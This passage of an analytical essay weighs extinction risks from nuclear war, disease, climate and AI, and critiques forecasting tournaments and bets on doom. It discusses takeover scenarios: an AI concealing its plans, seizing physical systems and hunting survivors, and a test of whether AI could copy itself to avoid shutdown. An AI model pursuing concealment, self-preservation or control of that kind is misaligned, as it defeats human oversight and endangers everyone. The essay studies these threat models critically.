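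These results answer some of the criticism, but not Deng and colleagues' main complaint, which was that FitCoal finds collapses that never happened. The results show that FitCoal detects real collapses, but a method can do that and still report false ones. For now the collapse is a disputed hypothesis, too uncertain to cite as a known near-extinction.

Even a real collapse might not have threatened every human population. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) infer that two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. They find a severe bottleneck in the larger one just after the split, while the other also existed. In a commentary on Hu and colleagues' paper, quoted by Popular Archaeology, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer point out that humans were probably widespread inside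 and outside Africa 800,000 to 900,000 years ago. Whatever shrank our ancestors' numbers therefore had limited or short-lived effects on other human populations.

### What a near-extinction would show

If a population of about 1,280 breeding individuals survived for 117,000 years, that would be strong evidence that a small human population can persist, and it would support Vermeer's figure of a few thousand. It would also mean that our ancestors once came close to dying out, which we cannot tell from how long humans have survived.

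It would show much less about whether today's population could fall as low as 1,280. Eight billion is about 6 million times that number. A loss of the same proportion now would leave between 76 million and 175 million people, depending on which estimate of the earlier population is right.

Our ancestors already lived by hunting and gathering, so a collapse did not deprive them of electricity or imported food. Many survivors today would have to learn to feed themselves, though they would have seeds, metal tools and books to help. The suspected cause of the ancient collapse was a cold, dry climate, which people can sometimes escape by moving, but moving would not help against a danger that reached every region at once.

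### Nuclear war, disease and climate change

Most victims of a nuclear war would die of hunger. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues (2022), cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predict less soot and milder effects. Even under the worst of these estimates, nearly 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

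Vermeer's team reached the same view in its study for RAND. It judged that even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads exploded, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, because people live in too many places and the warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. That figure is therefore hard to reject as too low, but no study has measured it.

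The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90 per cent of the Indigenous population. If a new disease killed the same share of people worldwide, 800 million would survive. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

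Engineered diseases are harder to assess because their designers might try to overcome the limits of natural ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the chance that one would kill everybody extremely low but do not rule it out. Ord's estimate of the danger over the next century is as high as 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that a pandemic would most plausibly cause extinction in combination with something else, but Vermeer's team thought a pandemic alone could plausibly do so. The main obstacle the team identified was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

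Most specialists who have studied climate change think it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill agree, and Vermeer's team expects people would move to places that were still habitable, near the poles if necessary. But Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one climate model, for example, certain low clouds break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide, which adds about 8 degrees of warming, though the model's creators stress how uncertain this is.

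Being spread across the planet protects humanity less from a change in the whole atmosphere than from war or disease, because such a change reaches everywhere on Earth. Vermeer's team found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but they could not rule out that deliberate and much more extreme heating of the planet would.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the idea that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. All three were sceptical of that threat at the start. They considered how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change.

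The team could not rule out a pandemic or extreme heating. But Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to carry one out.

- It would have to adopt the goal of causing extinction.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
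- It would have to keep operating after society had collapsed, because finishing the job would take further action.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

A list of necessary conditions can make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each condition had a 1 in 10 chance of being met, and all were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. But the last three are abilities, and an AI that had one of them might well have the others. If an AI with any one of the three always had the other two, the chance of meeting all four conditions would be 1 in 100.

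The RAND team's first condition, that the AI must have extinction as a goal, is also open to question. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a more widely discussed scenario in which a highly capable AI causes extinction through indifference. For instance, it might alter the environment on a large scale for some purpose of its own, and people might die as a result. The RAND team's condition applies to the scenarios it studied, in which the AI has to exploit an existing threat and pursue the survivors.

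### Threats that look for survivors

Isolated groups help protect humanity from extinction because an asteroid strikes once and a germ spreads only where people carry it. An intelligent adversary could look for the people it missed and try again, so this protection might not last.

In the earlier example of 100 communities, if every attempt has a fresh 95 per cent chance of wiping out each community that is left, the chance that everyone dies rises steeply with repeated attempts.

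| Attempts | Chance that all 100 communities die |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 98.8% |

The table assumes that the survivors of one attempt are as easy to reach as anyone else. If five of the communities are permanently out of reach, repeated attempts will kill the other 95 but never those five. The last survivors are likely to be the hardest to reach, so the real odds would rise more slowly than in the table. How much more slowly depends on whether the adversary can learn why it missed them.

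Human adversaries have usually wanted somebody to survive, if only themselves, but an AI might not. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out deadly attacks in the 1990s, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members.

In a reply to the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies and publicises existential risks, argues that once people lose control to an AI, they will probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to finish whatever it planned. It cites historical genocides as evidence that whoever controls a population can kill it without advanced technology. Many people survived those genocides because they escaped abroad or the killers lost power. Neither would be possible if an AI permanently controlled the whole world, but the argument depends on the assumption that an AI would gain such control.

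Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most forceful recent version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which develops the argument Yudkowsky made against Marcus in 2023. They argue that an AI far more capable than humanity would use the Earth's resources for aims nobody intended, and people would die as a side effect or because they were in the way. They do not claim to know how it would win. They compare it to the best chess program, against which a beginner can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

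If their premises are right, the usual sources of human resilience would give little protection. People can respond to a threat by quickly changing their behaviour, but an AI that planned and adapted faster than they do would have the advantage. Living somewhere as remote as Antarctica would not save people if the AI made the whole planet uninhabitable.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because both players start with equal forces and know all the rules, and the program can calculate as many positions as it needs before it moves. Even a perfect player loses from a bad enough position, and an AI would start without an army or factories of its own. It would also have to learn some facts about the physical world through experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a better thinker needs fewer experiments and can get people to do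 its work. That is plausible up to a point, but nobody knows how far intelligence can replace trial and error.

Delay also gives people more chances to discover a plan to kill them. If a secret plan had a 1 per cent chance of discovery each week, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for two years. People who discovered it could shut down computers, cut off supplies or isolate themselves. An AI that still depended on humans for electricity and repairs would lose both if it killed them. Delay therefore helps people for as long as they can still respond, and the billions of years that the Existential Risk Observatory describes would begin only after they had lost that ability.

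These replies are strongest against an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, or one that acts before it can maintain itself. They are weaker against an AI that waits, because companies might by then have given it control of power stations, factories and laboratories for ordinary commercial reasons, which would remove many of the physical obstacles.

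## Estimating the risk of something that has never happened

An engineered virus that could kill everyone does no harm if nobody makes it or if it never leaves the lab. The probability that a new technology causes extinction therefore depends on how likely people are to develop it, how likely they are to then use it or let it escape, and how likely that is to kill everyone.

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{arrives}) \times P(\text{used or escapes}) \times P(\text{everyone dies})$$

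The second probability applies only if the technology exists, and the third only if it has already been released. Suppose two people estimate the danger from such a virus over the next century.

| Question | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone make it? | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| If so, does anyone release it? | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| If so, does everyone die? | 1% | 10% | 10 |
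| All three | 0.02% | 1% | 50 |

Neither person gave an extreme answer, yet their totals differ fiftyfold. Most of the gap comes from the third question, about lethality. If they agreed on that, their totals would differ only fivefold.

The survival record doesn't help answer the first question and is only weak evidence on the third. The history of laboratory accidents and weapons programmes is much better evidence than the survival record on the second question, though it covers only decades.

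Someone unsure which estimate to believe should average the two, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, rather than adopt the more likely one. With 90 per cent confidence in the lower figure and 10 per cent in the higher, the risk comes to about 0.12 per cent, six times the lower figure. Most of that comes from the higher estimate.

How people divide up the problem also affects the answer, as with the RAND team's four conditions for extinction by AI. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander divides extinction by AI into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, it has the goal of killing everyone, and it succeeds. He notes that the last two are hard to separate. Some early systems may have hostile goals but be too weak to matter. If the second step refers to the first AI capable of killing everyone, the third is certain by definition.

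### Whether guesses should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such totals for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by citing past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or relying on personal judgement.

The risk from asteroids can be estimated from past frequency and from physical theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that the proposed reference classes, such as extinct animals and the industrial revolution, are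 no help in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks, though it might be a reason to trust that judgement. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

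These numbers are so large because few of the imagined events have a probability below 1 per cent. A test using only one-in-a-million events would expose the second forecaster much sooner. Over 300 such forecasts, that forecaster would expect about three of the events to happen and give only a 5 per cent chance that none would. Such a test can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks. But passing it would show skill at forecasting events like lightning strikes, and that skill may not carry over to extinction.

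Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. One common rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of their range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the rule rewards reporting the average of that range. This is less of a fault than they suggest, because a decision-maker needs the average, as in the example of the two estimates for a virus.

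Their main argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they could accept, and a risk estimate with no method behind it does not provide that justification. They therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI development. They still favour government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The objection is fair because a government that declines to use a risk estimate still has to decide how much a precaution is worth.

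The two estimates for the virus show when that decision depends on the number used. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.02 per cent risk means 1.6 million expected deaths, and a 1 per cent risk means 80 million. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent 160,000 expected deaths on the lower estimate and 8 million on the higher. Better security at a few hundred laboratories would be well worth the money on either estimate. A ban on a whole field of medicine might be justified only on the higher one. In such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask where the number came from.

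### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI's long-term effects. He argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody in the first years of the printing press foresaw what it would do. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

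In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the inference that things will be fine because nobody knows how they will go. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be little reason to assume it was harmless.

He also considers the idea that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. But counting outcomes doesn't give the probability of extinction, because the list can be any length and its items need not be equally probable. If one outcome in a list of 100 is the death of all humans, the risk appears to be 1 per cent, and adding 100 harmless outcomes appears to halve it. Several unlikely scenarios can also have the same result. If 20 of 100 equally likely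 scenarios ended in extinction, each would have a 1 per cent chance, but the risk of extinction would be 20 per cent.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar problem. He says that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will do neither" cannot all have a probability of 50 per cent, because at most one can be true. He accepts that people usually need base rates and specific arguments to do better, and he complains that Cowen offered neither.

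Cowen's best reply is that a safe status quo is not available, since the long period of peace and slow technological change that Americans have enjoyed was going to end anyway. Stopping AI would give up its benefits, including its possible help against other dangers, and might leave the lead to China. These are reasons to accept a risk, as a patient might accept a dangerous operation, but they are not evidence that the risk is small. Cowen also supports AI safety work and has funded some of it. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), which describes a podcast he recorded a little later, presents his position as a demand that people worried about AI make a more convincing case. That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to pure agnosticism.

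### Starting from the rate for mammals

Some forecasters derive a base rate for human extinction from the lifespan of mammal species, which is typically about a million years. They start from a risk of one in a million per year and raise it only if there is strong evidence. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a lower estimate of one in 10 million per year over the next decade.

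This approach helps people avoid giving a vivid story too much weight. One in a million per year is 0.01 per cent per century, so anyone who claims a 1 per cent risk this century has to explain why it should be a hundred times higher. A convincing account of how a virus might escape isn't enough if similar accounts are easy to invent for dangers that never materialise.

Critics answer that almost none of those million years included advanced technology. The extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world supports their argument. A forecast of the giant ground sloth's survival based on the long-run average extinction rate would have been badly wrong, because that average came from a world without human hunters.

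The mammal rate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but raising it a hundredfold takes less evidence than it may seem to. A piece of evidence that is 100 times as likely if humans are about to die out as if they are not would raise a risk of 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. The discovery of a large asteroid on a collision course with Earth would be much stronger evidence. The dispute is over how much weight to give a technology that does not exist yet. The mammal record alone does not justify giving it almost none.

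### Whether this century is exceptional

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a different reason for starting low. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, he argues that people should be very reluctant to believe that they live at the most influential time in history. If civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, and nothing else is known about them, the chance that any particular one is the most influential is

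$$\frac{1}{n}$$

If a civilisation lasts a million centuries, the chance that a randomly chosen century is its most influential is one in a million. MacAskill thinks the usual arguments that our time is special are too informal to overcome such low odds, and are more likely to be mistaken than right. He also argues that people's ability to influence the future has tended to grow with their knowledge and wealth, so later generations will probably have more of it than we do.

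The argument is about influence, but it matters for extinction because people who fear extinction often believe that the present is unusually dangerous. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting a million centuries would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high now and hopes for a very long future must therefore expect the risk to fall, which would make the present more dangerous than most of that future.

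Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, argues in a reply in the journal *Analysis* that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways. He also criticises both arguments.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the figure of 1/*n* is that ordinary evidence can overcome very low odds. The chance that a lottery ticket wins may be one in many millions, but a holder who checks twice that the numbers match can still be confident of having won. People know a good deal about the present century, including that it is one of the first in which a single weapon could destroy a city. About 2,000 earlier centuries of human history had nothing similar.

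Later centuries may also have such weapons, or worse ones. In that case our century would be dangerous without being exceptional. MacAskill's argument therefore counts more against the belief that danger is concentrated in our own time than against the belief that the danger is high.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to extinction because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Prizes are also a problem, since nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction.

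The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tried to get round this problem. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments and predicting one another's forecasts, as well as for answers to short-term questions. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

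The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports the main results of a forecasting tournament. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so these figures include cases in which a few people survive and might recover.

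Alexander observes that the two groups gave similar answers where past data was plentiful. They agreed closely about global warming, and the experts' estimate for a large natural pandemic, 8 per cent, was only twice the superforecasters'. But their estimates for extinction by AI differed eightfold. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

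There are reasons to doubt both groups. According to comments on the announcement, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, found that many of his fellow superforecasters dismissed its recent progress as hype, and he noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning.

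The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody in that discussion knew how much smaller.

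Ord's estimates are higher than either group's. In *The Precipice*, he put the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at about 1 in 6. The total is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, although *The Extinction Tournament* describes it as the chance of extinction. The table compares his figures with the superforecasters', using numbers a reader compiled in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement.

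| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021 to 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.01% | About 3% |
| All causes | 1% | About 17% |

Ord's wider definition cannot explain all of these differences. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord thought an engineered disease was about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

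Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is easier to explain if people were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were carefully updating on the evidence. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

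### Why sceptics and worriers disagree about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study to find the source of the disagreement, published as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The institute recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, and asked them to work together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent.

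The study's definition of existential catastrophe included collapses in which the population or world economy stayed very small for at least a million years. The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between them shows how far apart informed people can be but does not measure how opinion is divided in general.

The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The median sceptic said 90 per cent and the median worrier said 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

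Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The worriers started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

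The participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

Over 1,000 years, the groups' estimates were surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median worrier 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in that time. The worriers expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that even a 1 per cent risk was high. People can therefore give a low estimate of extinction this century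 without believing that AI is harmless.

### How the early forecasts have turned out

By September 2025, researchers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

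The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did much better than the public, but no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended existing trends.

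The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk, so we cannot use the scores to decide whose estimates of extinction to believe. The mistakes about AI suggest that many superforecasters misjudged how quickly the technology would arrive. But when the organisers asked superforecasters, before the scoring, to suppose that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 per cent. To come close to the worriers' figures, they would also have to change their minds about what happens after such AI arrives.

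### Betting on extinction

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on the end of the world by having the optimist pay first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) describes giving Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as intact if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

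This bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems, because it is also a loan. If safe investments earn 2 per cent a year above inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. Agreeing to repay $200 is then a good deal only for someone who thinks the chance of never having to repay is above about 35 per cent. If investments earn 5 per cent, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent after inflation, the rate at which he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Caplan had won all his public bets, and Yudkowsky also hoped to exploit that record by having him bet on survival.

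*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" there). Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. The effective interest rate is at least 19 per cent a year, so the bet is better evidence that Colbourn expects the world to end. If safe investments return 2 per cent, he would expect to gain only if he put the chance of extinction in under four years at about 46 per cent or more. In the earlier €10,000 bet, which runs to the end of 2027, Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent once human-level AI arrives, which he expected within five years.

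Caplan argues that people who really expected the world to end would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But most worried forecasters do not expect the end so soon. Someone who in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would have put the chance of reaching 2030 at about 98 per cent. They would have little reason to run up debts, and could lose a bet like Caplan's without having been wrong.
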